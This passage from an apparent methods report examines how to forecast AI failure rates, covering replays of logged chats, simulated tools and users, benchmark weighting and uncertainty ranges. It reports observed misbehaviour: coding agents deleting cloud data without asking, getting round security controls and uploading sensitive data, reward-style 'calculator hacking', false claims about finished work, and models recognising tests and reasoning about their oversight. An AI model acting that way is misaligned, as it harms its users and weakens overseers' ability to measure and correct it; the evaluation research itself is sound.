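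The set-up also seems to have become more faithful. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures include only the B ÷ real rate part of the error, so they are not forecasting errors. There is no published forecasting error for GPT-5.5. Before that release, OpenAI ran the new model on GPT-5.4's traffic and warned that traffic and internal processing drift over time. The GPT-5.6 card then says that the simulation had changed too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates. OpenAI therefore did not complete the fifth step for that release, which is the step that makes the method a checkable forecast.

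### Failures that nobody has catalogued

The old model's failure rates can't predict a failure that the old model didn't have. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. Finding new failures is probably the best reason to replay a log even when most rates don't change, but the evidence is a single retrospective example of a fairly common behaviour.

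They registered a limit on how common a failure such a search could miss in GPT-5.4's real traffic. A new kind of failure that occurs 2.86 times in 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such kinds of failure, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The search found nothing new, so if the assumptions hold, no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies.

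The assumption that the search finds every failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample is weak. The search found calculator hacking, but one success is little evidence that it finds them all. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate the method can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will usually be absent from a replay of this size.

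### Whether models recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they seem to recognise a test, so a test can contain the right questions in the right proportions and still give the wrong failure rate. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real traffic, simulated traffic and ordinary tests. The ordinary tests included public coding and mathematics benchmarks and tests for deceptive behaviour.

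A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete records and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of ordinary test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of records from real traffic and 5.1% from simulated traffic. Tests were often recognizable from their format alone, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

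A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it while it answers, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit remarks about being tested for alignment and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how others oversee the model. Explicit remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real traffic. Metagaming appeared in 0.84% to 76% of runs across the groups of ordinary tests, compared with 0.12% of real traffic. The rates in the simulations were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

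That is good evidence that replayed chats contain few of the cues that let models recognise ordinary tests. It applies to GPT-5.2 in chat, where the prefix is a real conversation and the model writes a single reply. OpenAI is more cautious about agents. It says in *How we measure alignment* that deployment simulation faces the same problem as other tests, because inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. It expects newer models to get better at spotting these inconsistencies. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and expects tests to become more misleading over time.

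The resulting error can make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI found that models with a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests had some value for ranking models even where their rates were wrong.

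### Replaying coding agents with simulated tools

An agent's run depends on files, servers and other people's changes, and few of these are still in the same state when a developer replays the run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would avoid this problem, but it could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the response it predicts the real tool would have given.

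They tried this on the 120,000 or so Codex runs from OpenAI's employees, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of the original run, so that the same command gets the same result, including any temporary outage
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can actually execute commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses from other runs
- read-only access to network services

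To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the real and the simulated ending of a run in random order and asked which was real. Without the four kinds of help, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. They had refined the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model itself as the judge, OpenAI reports 42%, so the judge did slightly better than chance.

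Two sets of runs can look alike and still fail at different rates. A judge that compares typical endings might miss a difference in how often an agent deletes something important, because such deletions are rare in both sets. The record of the original run also helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour agreed with those in real traffic, but only just within the margins of error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real use inside the company. This is the closest thing to a confirmed forecast for agents, but some of the prefixes came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the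 forecast did not rest only on the old model's traffic.

The serious misbehaviour includes deleting cloud data without asking, getting round security controls, and uploading possibly sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest reported rate, 0.00251, means about one coding task in 400. At that rate, an employee who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would see such misbehaviour about once every 20 working days. By September 2026 OpenAI had repeated the exercise with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

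All these figures depend on graders recognising rare events. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi complained that OpenAI used only 21 serious transcripts to check how well its classifiers identify serious cases in an earlier release. Even a classifier that caught all 21 could, at the 95% confidence level, be missing up to 13% of serious cases.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay the public WildChat conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

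Using two- to three-year-old conversations from different users thus worsened the forecasts less than one might expect. For ordinary chat, a rough input distribution seems to be enough for a rough forecast. In the companion study, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 is therefore consistent with a real rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this imprecise can separate common failures from rare ones but can't show that a model meets a limit.

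WildChat prefixes also gave a surprisingly accurate estimate of the rate of a failure that none of the original conversations could contain. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on these prefixes as in real use.

The forecasts were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most connected with agents, such as false claims about tools, finished work or work in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories, but this figure can't be on the same scale as their averages. The average error for all eight misaligned behaviours is 3.6, which is too low if six of the eight had errors 37 times as large as the rest. They don't explain the difference. The finding that forecasts were worse for these six categories is more secure, because a separate score that allows for chance in rare events was also significantly worse for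 them. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where few conversations involve agents, so how well a public chat log would predict failures in Codex remains untested.

An outside auditor faces another obstacle, because companies don't usually publish their models' chains of thought. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, hiding the chains of thought from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a confident answer may look dishonest only to someone who has read the doubts behind it.

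Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They sampled each model's replies to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check them for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This agreement is puzzling because WildChat consists mostly of short, harmless chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common misbehaviour may predict serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall score may also mostly reflect common failures, but they don't know which is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may be biased when judging other OpenAI models. Using another OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out bias. For the other companies' models, nobody could compare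 the results with real traffic.

### Checks from outside OpenAI

OpenAI developed the method, chose the categories, trained the graders, and owns both the models and the traffic. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the forecasts and compared them with real failure rates, which would require access to its logs. Press coverage has not provided an independent check. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% figures and several of the stated limits, but left out the comparison with the old model's rates.

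Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly, reported the one that failed, and published corrections that weakened their own results, which many company studies don't do. Almost all the criticisms here of the GPT-5.4 forecasts come from their own tables. But registration doesn't show whether the graders are accurate or whether the excluded traffic behaves differently, because checking either requires reading conversations. An auditor with access to a sample of real and simulated replies could grade them independently and repeat the comparison. OpenAI could also invite other developers to run the same test on their own traffic, which would show whether the forecasts work beyond closely related GPT-5 models.

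## Distributions built from user populations and task lists

Most outside auditors can't see a chat provider's logs, and a company launching its first assistant doesn't have any. Both can still try to construct an operational profile, either by recruiting people who resemble the future users and recording what they ask, or by listing the tasks the system should handle and deciding how much weight to give each. Both methods can produce realistic test inputs, but finding out how often those inputs occur is much harder.

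### Recruiting people and recording their questions

A researcher who starts from people can calculate the share of a task group in all use as

w = (r₁·q₁ + r₂·q₂ + … + r_n·q_n) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n)

where r is the number of demands a person makes in a month and q is the fraction of that person's demands that fall into the group. This requires a sample of the right people, and for each of them both an amount of use and a mix of uses.

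Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected some data on all three in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, though their purpose was to study how people's preferences about a model's answers vary with background and culture. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models.

The PRISM Alignment Dataset includes two groups of 300 people matched to British and American census data on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, it uses 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region similar weight. The matched groups were still somewhat skewed, and everyone in the study spoke English and worked on Prolific. A census also describes all adults, while an operational profile must describe the users of a particular service, and about 16% of the participants had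 never knowingly used a language model.

PRISM has only survey answers on how often people use language models. About 7% of participants used them every day, 21% every week and 20% every month. If each use is one conversation, daily users make up 15% of these three groups but account for about two thirds of the conversations. Because PRISM asked everyone for six conversations, it gives daily users less than a quarter of the weight they would have in a usage log.

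The mix of uses depends even more on the study's design. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something related to their values, and two about something controversial in their community, so two thirds of the conversations have a prescribed theme. The controversial ones often concerned abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while participants who could choose any topic tended to choose popular culture, recipes and travel. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a significant priming effect. PRISM was not designed to measure how often people ask chatbots about abortion, and it can't be used for that.

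The free conversations are better evidence, but they still differ from ordinary use. Participants paid £9 an hour to talk to a model about anything may not have a problem to solve, and are probably less likely to paste in a broken spreadsheet or a worrying letter from the bank. They also had to continue every conversation past the first reply, and the models had instructions to keep their replies to 50 words.

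Survey questions about purpose avoid some of these problems, but they measure shares of people rather than shares of use. In PRISM, 49% of respondents selected research overviews, 37% professional work, 31% creative writing and 27% programming. These four figures alone add up to 144% because each person could choose several purposes. Someone who programs once a month counts as much as someone who programs all day.

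PRISM is more useful for comparing groups of people, which is difficult with a log that doesn't record who its users are. After controlling for conversation type, Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel. A company planning an assistant for pensioners could take that as a reason not to adopt the usage profile of a general chat service.

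An overall ranking of models from PRISM also partly reflects the decision to ask for equal numbers of each type of conversation. The small open model zephyr-7b ranked high on controversial subjects but not in the free conversations, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

A study to estimate frequencies could recruit people in a similar way and then record what they ask in daily use for several weeks. It would measure r and q directly. Some people would refuse to take part, and others would leave out their most private questions, so the data would have some of the same gaps as a provider's log. However, outsiders could run the study.

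### Replacing the people with models

Since human participants are slow and expensive, testers often have a language model play the user. The probability of a conversation depends on how often people have a particular goal and on how people with that goal behave in the conversation, and simulated users can help only with the second part. Some testers also give simulated users difficult personalities to provoke failures, but this doesn't estimate how people use the model.

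In the largest comparison of real and simulated users, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals in new conversations. Because the researchers copied the goals from the log, the goals occur as often in the simulation as in the log, whereas testers who invent goals also have to make up how often each one occurs.

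To compare behaviour, the researchers had a model describe how each user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real and simulated conversations in each. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the shares are identical. The divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. The best simulator for writing scored 0.411, even with the advantage of having been trained on WildChat. A simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones at least 90.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

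When simulating users in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced terse messages or blunt orders, and it produced too many greetings and thanks. Part of the measured gap may come from the assistant, since WildChat's users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the simulated users were talking to a much newer Qwen model, and people behave differently when they get better answers. But the newer assistant is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference or all the extra politeness.

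Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how such differences affect a failure rate. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves airline and retail customers and a language model normally plays the customer. They gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. A tester who used the simulator with the highest rate would report a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, an underestimate of about two-fifths.

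The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a real customer might only say she needs help with a return.

Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for this leniency, because the error doesn't always have the same sign. The agent did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with humans. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing, not greater realism. They also instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in their study. On a sample of 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but the average gap between success rates with the simulator and with humans grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

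The 63.6% figure from human participants is a better estimate of how the agent copes with people on these tasks, but it isn't a failure probability for an airline. The participants were mostly English-speaking Americans acting out instructions on a card, and τ-bench's 165 tasks don't reproduce any airline's actual mix of calls.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides the most favourable evidence for simulated users. It used 909 annotated conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, and gave each simulator a profile of a real user's background and style. The simulators' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements, which is high enough to be useful for comparing assistants. But rank correlation measures only ordering, so it could be perfect even if a simulator raised every assistant's success rate by 14 points. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing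 agents broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. A tester who wants a failure probability would also need that smaller set to estimate how far off the simulated rates are.

### Lists of tasks

A tester can also ignore users and list everything the system might have to do. HELM, a test suite that Stanford researchers released in 2022, did this with a grid. Each row is a scenario that combines a task, a kind of text and a language, such as answering questions about encyclopedia articles in English, and each column is a quality to measure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that HELM added calibration, robustness, fairness and efficiency to the usual accuracy scores. Empty cells make omissions easy to see, but a scenario that millions of people use every day gets one row, the same as a scenario that hardly anyone uses.

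The usual task list for work is O*NET, the American government's database of occupations, which breaks about a thousand jobs down into tasks, skills and general work activities. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) tests models on 263 written tasks that cover all 35 O*NET skills at three levels of difficulty, with seven or eight tasks per skill. However, those skills include repairing equipment, and a text prompt can test only what a model writes about a repair.

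O*NET includes ratings of how often workers do each task, but not of how often they ask a language model for help with it. A nurse may check blood pressure twenty times a day without ever asking a chatbot about it, but ask for help with the shift rota every week.

The best-known test built from O*NET is GDPval. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how OpenAI chose its contents:

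1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP.
2. Within each sector they took the five occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital (one sector has only four).
3. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote tasks based on their own work.
4. They included 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, or 1,320 in total, and published five per occupation.

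Economic weight therefore determined which occupations were included, but not how much each counts. Registered nurses earn $323 billion a year in total and concierges $1.8 billion, but each occupation has 30 tasks. An unweighted average treats them as equally important, though "GDP" in the name might suggest otherwise.

GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Occupational experts rated the published tasks 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but a task can be typical of an occupation without being typical of what its members ask a model. The published tasks cover 26 of O*NET's 41 work activities and 14% of the individual tasks that O*NET lists for these occupations. They leave out work that requires proprietary software, personal data or talking to colleagues.

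These prompts are also written differently from those in ordinary use. Experts judged 89% of the prompts well specified, whereas people often leave out what a model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

A tester would also have to turn GDPval's score into a failure rate. The score is the share of cases in which experts judge the model's work as good as or better than a human professional's, and a model can lose that comparison without failing the task. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 won about 39% of comparisons, at most about 18% of its work was bad or catastrophic.

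### Coverage without frequency

A longer task list improves coverage, but the tester still has to find the weights. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 new tasks that adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44, and says that the set isn't a GDP-weighted sample. If a tester averaged equally over all 80 occupations instead of the original 44, the weight of nurses would fall from 2.3% to 1.25%, even if nurses' use of models hadn't changed.

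Benchmark counts can also overstate how well a collection of tests covers an activity. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches 452 public benchmarks to O*NET's 41 work activities and finds at least one benchmark for 24 of them. The 17 activities without any are physical or managerial. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, which could make it seem like one of the better-tested activities. But 13 of the 21 are versions of MMLU and MMMU, which consist of exam-style questions. Two more are versions of HealthBench, which tests health conversations and is much closer to the subject.

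Several recent studies compare benchmarks with the outside world, but usually with jobs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matches 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O*NET's occupations. This is a good way to find kinds of work that agent developers neglect, but it compares benchmarks with the American labour market rather than with what people ask agents to do. *Working with AI* (2025), which studies usage, warns that occupational benchmarks are hand-crafted and may not represent "the true distribution of AI usage". Zhao similarly notes that covering representative tasks doesn't establish a match to actual use.

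Directly comparing benchmarks with use requires sorting both into the same list of tasks. The AI companies already sort their logs by O*NET task, and *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gives outsiders a way to do the same with public chats, using openly available models. Its program summarises each chat and finds the three O*NET tasks closest to the summary. Someone still has to decide how to divide a chat's weight among the three, and some chats don't correspond to any kind of work.

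### The same results with two sets of weights

Suppose a model attempts all 1,320 GDPval tasks and fails 126 of them, by some agreed definition of failure. The table sorts the results into four groups of sectors. The GDP shares come from Patwardhan and colleagues, scaled up so that the nine sectors total 100%. The failures and logged shares are invented, and the logged shares represent a hypothetical service popular with programmers, who belong to professional services.

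| Sectors | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate | GDP share | Logged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, retail, wholesale | 420 | 21 | 5% | 30.9% | 12% |
| Professional services | 150 | 30 | 20% | 10.7% | 55% |
| Real estate | 150 | 15 | 10% | 18.2% | 3% |
| Manufacturing, health, finance, information | 600 | 60 | 10% | 40.2% | 30% |

Weighted by GDP, the failure rate is

0.309 × 5% + 0.107 × 20% + 0.182 × 10% + 0.402 × 10% = 9.5%

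and weighted by logged use it is

0.12 × 5% + 0.55 × 20% + 0.03 × 10% + 0.30 × 10% = 14.9%.

Both calculations use the same model, tasks and grading. The unweighted result, 126 out of 1,320, also happens to be 9.5%.

Both weightings are reasonable, but they measure different things. The GDP figure estimates how often the model would fail if it took on work from each sector in proportion to the sector's output, which an economist might want to know. The logged figure estimates how often the service's current users encounter a failure at work, assuming their requests resemble GDPval's tasks. A company deciding whether to release the model needs the logged figure.

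A sector's share of GDP is not a reliable guide to how much office work it contains. Real estate has the largest share of the nine sectors partly because national accounts include the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, which doesn't correspond to tasks people give language models. Workers in GDPval's five real-estate occupations earn $62 billion a year in total, compared with $741 billion for the five occupations in professional services. Weighting the groups by total wages gives a failure rate of 10.9%. Wages don't measure shares of prompts either, since well-paid people may use a model rarely and badly paid people may use it constantly.

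All three figures cover only work, which is a minority of the messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans, so no weighting of GDPval could estimate how often such a service fails its users overall. (A tester who has several plausible sets of weights and no way to choose among them can report a range instead.)

### The population behind the error bars

Test results often come with a margin of error, which can make them seem to apply to actual use. The usual justification for the margin comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which assumes that the test questions are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. The test score then estimates the average score over that population. For right-or-wrong questions, the formula for the margin of error is the same as for a usage share estimated from a log, with the score in place of the share.

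Miller says only that the larger population reflects the skill the test is supposed to measure. For most benchmarks, the most natural reading is that it contains the questions the same authors would have written if they had kept writing in the same way. The margin of error then describes how much the score might have differed with another batch of their questions, but it doesn't account for the difference between their questions and users' questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make a related criticism, that Miller's method implicitly assumes the data represent the operational profile but doesn't model that profile.

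In the example above, the GDP-weighted failure rate is 9.5%, with a margin of about 1.6 percentage points (7.9% to 11.1%). The rate weighted by logged use is 14.9%, far outside that interval. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 9.5%.

The population also affects the margin of error. If the claim is about the 1,320 tasks themselves, no tasks were sampled, so the only uncertainty comes from the model answering differently each time. Miller shows how to separate this from the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one many times removes up to two thirds of the variance. Only adding more questions can reduce the remaining third.

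The formula is roughly right for claims about future tasks in the same 44 occupations. For a claim about all office work, the occupations are also a sample, and a model's results on tasks from the same occupation will tend to be correlated. Miller's clustered standard errors allow for this. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, they were three times as large as simple standard errors for Anthropic models. But this correction assumes that the groups were drawn at random, and OpenAI chose occupations for their total wages. Occupations with low total wages had no chance of selection, so GDPval alone can't be used to estimate how the model would do on their tasks.

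Error bars are still useful for benchmarks. *evalci* (2026), a software package that applies Miller's methods, includes a new analysis of a public ranking of models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Someone choosing between two neighbours in that ranking should know that their order could be due to chance, even if the test has little to do with the intended use.

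The margin of error for a claim about use is meaningful if the tester drew the inputs at random from the traffic in question, as OpenAI does when it replays logged conversations. It is also meaningful if the tester sampled at random within each task group and knows each group's share of use.

Weighting a benchmark after the fact makes its estimate less precise. In the example, 55% of the weight rests on the 150 tasks from professional services, and the margin around 14.9% is 3.6 points, more than twice the margin around the GDP figure. A tester who knew the logged shares and had a rough idea of the failure rates could have divided the 1,320 tasks better. The standard rule makes the number of tasks in each group proportional to w · √(p · (1 − p)), where w is the group's share of use and p its failure rate. Here the rule gives about 840 tasks from professional services and about 35 from real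 estate, which would reduce the margin to 1.9 points. OpenAI's 30 tasks per occupation are a reasonable choice for someone who wants to cover the list evenly and doesn't know who will use the model.

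## Failure rates when usage frequencies are uncertain

A company that can't measure a task group's exact share of use can often still estimate a range for it. For example, it might be confident that tax questions make up between 1% and 10% of what people ask. A profile made of such ranges gives a range of failure probabilities instead of a single one.

### The range that a rough profile allows

Suppose an assistant gets three kinds of request. In tests it fails on 0.1% of requests to rewrite a text, 1% of factual questions and 5% of tax questions. Factual questions make up 20% to 40% of use, tax questions make up 1% to 10%, and rewriting requests make up the rest. These numbers are invented, but a tenfold range for tax questions is plausible, given the jump in tax conversations with Claude before the American filing deadline.

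| Task group | Failure rate | Share in the most favourable mix | Share in the least favourable mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.1% | 79% | 50% |
| Factual questions | 1% | 20% | 40% |
| Tax questions | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.33% | 0.95% |

Because the shares must add up to 100%, each extra percentage point of tax questions replaces a point of rewriting and adds 0.049 points to the overall failure rate. An extra point of factual questions adds only 0.009 points. Tax questions are the smallest group, but uncertainty about their share accounts for 0.44 points of the range's 0.62-point width.

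More tests make each group's failure rate more precise but can't narrow this range of 0.33% to 0.95%. With 10,000 tests per group, the 95% margin of error at each end widens the range to 0.27% to 1.04%. With a million tests per group, it would be 0.32% to 0.96%.

Usage data narrows the range of possible failure rates. If the company sorted about 1,800 randomly chosen conversations by topic and found that 5% concerned tax, it would know that share to within about one percentage point. The range would then shrink to 0.48% to 0.75%, provided the sorting was accurate.

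### HIP-LLM and sets of prior beliefs

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed HIP-LLM, a method that combines test results with a usage profile. HIP stands for "hierarchical imprecise probability".

The method is Bayesian. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs held before the tests, and updates it with the results. For a coin, a common type of prior works like extra flips added to the observed ones. If the prior is equivalent to 2 heads and 2 tails, someone who then sees 3 heads in 10 flips estimates the chance of heads as 5/14, or 36%.

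Imprecise probability replaces the single prior with a set of priors. If the assessor allows anything from 1 to 3 imaginary heads and 1 to 3 imaginary tails, the estimate after 3 heads in 10 flips ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. (The paper gives 31% to 38% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.) After 300 heads in 1,000 flips, the same set of priors would give 30.0% to 30.2%.

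HIP-LLM applies this idea to a hierarchy, with the whole model at the top, subject areas such as coding below it, and task groups such as basic Python problems at the bottom.

1. Count the model's successes in the tests for each task group.
2. Give all task groups in a subject area a shared prior, so that a group with few test results borrows information from the others. Subject areas don't borrow from each other.
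3. Weight each group's success rate by its share of the subject area, then weight the subject areas by their shares of all use.
4. Repeat the calculation for many priors from the permitted set and report the lowest and highest results.

The method can also estimate the chance that the next n tasks will all succeed. For the assistant above, the chance of 100 successful requests in a row lies between about 38% and 72%, depending on the mix.

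HIP-LLM's ranges come from the choice of prior, so they shrink as test results accumulate, like the range for the coin. Uncertainty about use doesn't shrink this way. The method can accept probability distributions for the usage shares, but the published experiments use fixed shares. The researchers reran the calculation with different shares to see how use affects the results.

They did this for the two reading tests, BoolQ and RACE-H. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which consists of multiple-choice questions at high-school level. The table shows weighted averages of the published scores for the three mixes they tried.

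| Share of RACE-H in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

These mixes are illustrative, not measured. The 51.7% is RACE-H's share of the questions in the two tests, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that using dataset sizes this way doesn't solve the problem of obtaining a real profile. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, is still useful. A company that knows little about its users needs to worry less about the mix if it chooses a model that does about equally well on every kind of question.

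Some of the published results need checking. Combining the paper's scores using its weights for all four test sets gives an overall success rate of about 68% for GPT-4o and 80–81% for the other three models, yet the paper describes GPT-4o as the second most reliable of the four and puts all of them at 80% or more. The paper also reports a simulation with a known true success rate. For two of the three profiles tested with large samples, HIP-LLM's reported medians lie below the 90% intervals that should contain them, so the simulation can't show how much a more accurate profile improves the estimate.

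### Workflows with several agents

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend HIP-LLM to systems in which several agents work on the same demand. They also show how to turn a usage log into a range for each share. If m of M logged demands belong to a group, its share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is a number of imaginary extra demands. At the lower end none of them belong to the group, and at the upper end all of them do. With s = 2, a group with 10 of 100 logged demands has a share of 9.8% to 11.8%, and a listed group that doesn't appear in the log has 0% to 2.0%. This range covers only the choice of prior. The ordinary sampling error for 10 in 100 is about six points either way, so an assessor who relied on the formula alone would be overconfident.

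In the system they studied, three agents answer and a program takes a majority vote. If v is the chance that the voting step itself fails, and T the chance that at least two agents fail, then

failure rate = v + (1 − v) · T

so no number of extra agents can push the failure rate below v. The assessor calculates this for each task group and weights the results by the groups' shares of use.

The program in the case study looks up a chemical's official hazard statements. Three agents, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B (a small open model), each read images of the chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and list the statements. The program keeps each statement that a majority of the agents report.

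Each agent processed each of nine substances ten times. Two of the substances have a single hazard statement, and the agents never failed on them. The other seven have several. The researchers assumed that substances with a single statement make up 20% of use and that the voting step fails 0.1% of the time.

| Set-up | Failures on substances with several statements | Estimated overall failure rate |
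|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the agents' results | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from the actual votes | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protects a company that might otherwise have picked a bad model, but it doesn't clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the calculated failure rate would be between 8.3% and 10.8%, hardly better than Gemini alone.

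Tunctürk and colleagues then let the share of substances with a single statement vary from 5% to 35%. The calculated range for the vote widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points (2.9% to 6.7%). They conclude that the evidence about the agents limits the claim more than the evidence about use does. But this conclusion depends on the interval they chose for illustration. With no assumptions about the mix, the range would have been 0.1% to 6.9%, and most of its width would have come from uncertainty about use.

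Even a log of requests could not have supplied the shares, because it would contain only the names or structures of the substances. The groups depend on the number of hazard statements, which is part of the correct answer. Task groups need a definition that someone can apply to the input alone. The researchers suggest molecular size as a possible substitute for the number of hazard statements.

The 267 completed runs are also weaker evidence about the agents than 267 independent demands would be, because ten runs on the same substance are not independent. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the calculated range became 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote and 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini. The only failed vote occurred when a server error removed Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining agents missed a statement. The calculation didn't include server errors, although they also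 occur when the system is in use.

### Tests that followed a different profile

A company may already have test results in which the mix of requests doesn't match what its users send. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give an upper limit on the probability of failure for this situation. They had in mind software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Testers correct this software after any failure and restart the test from the beginning, so the final test contains no failures.

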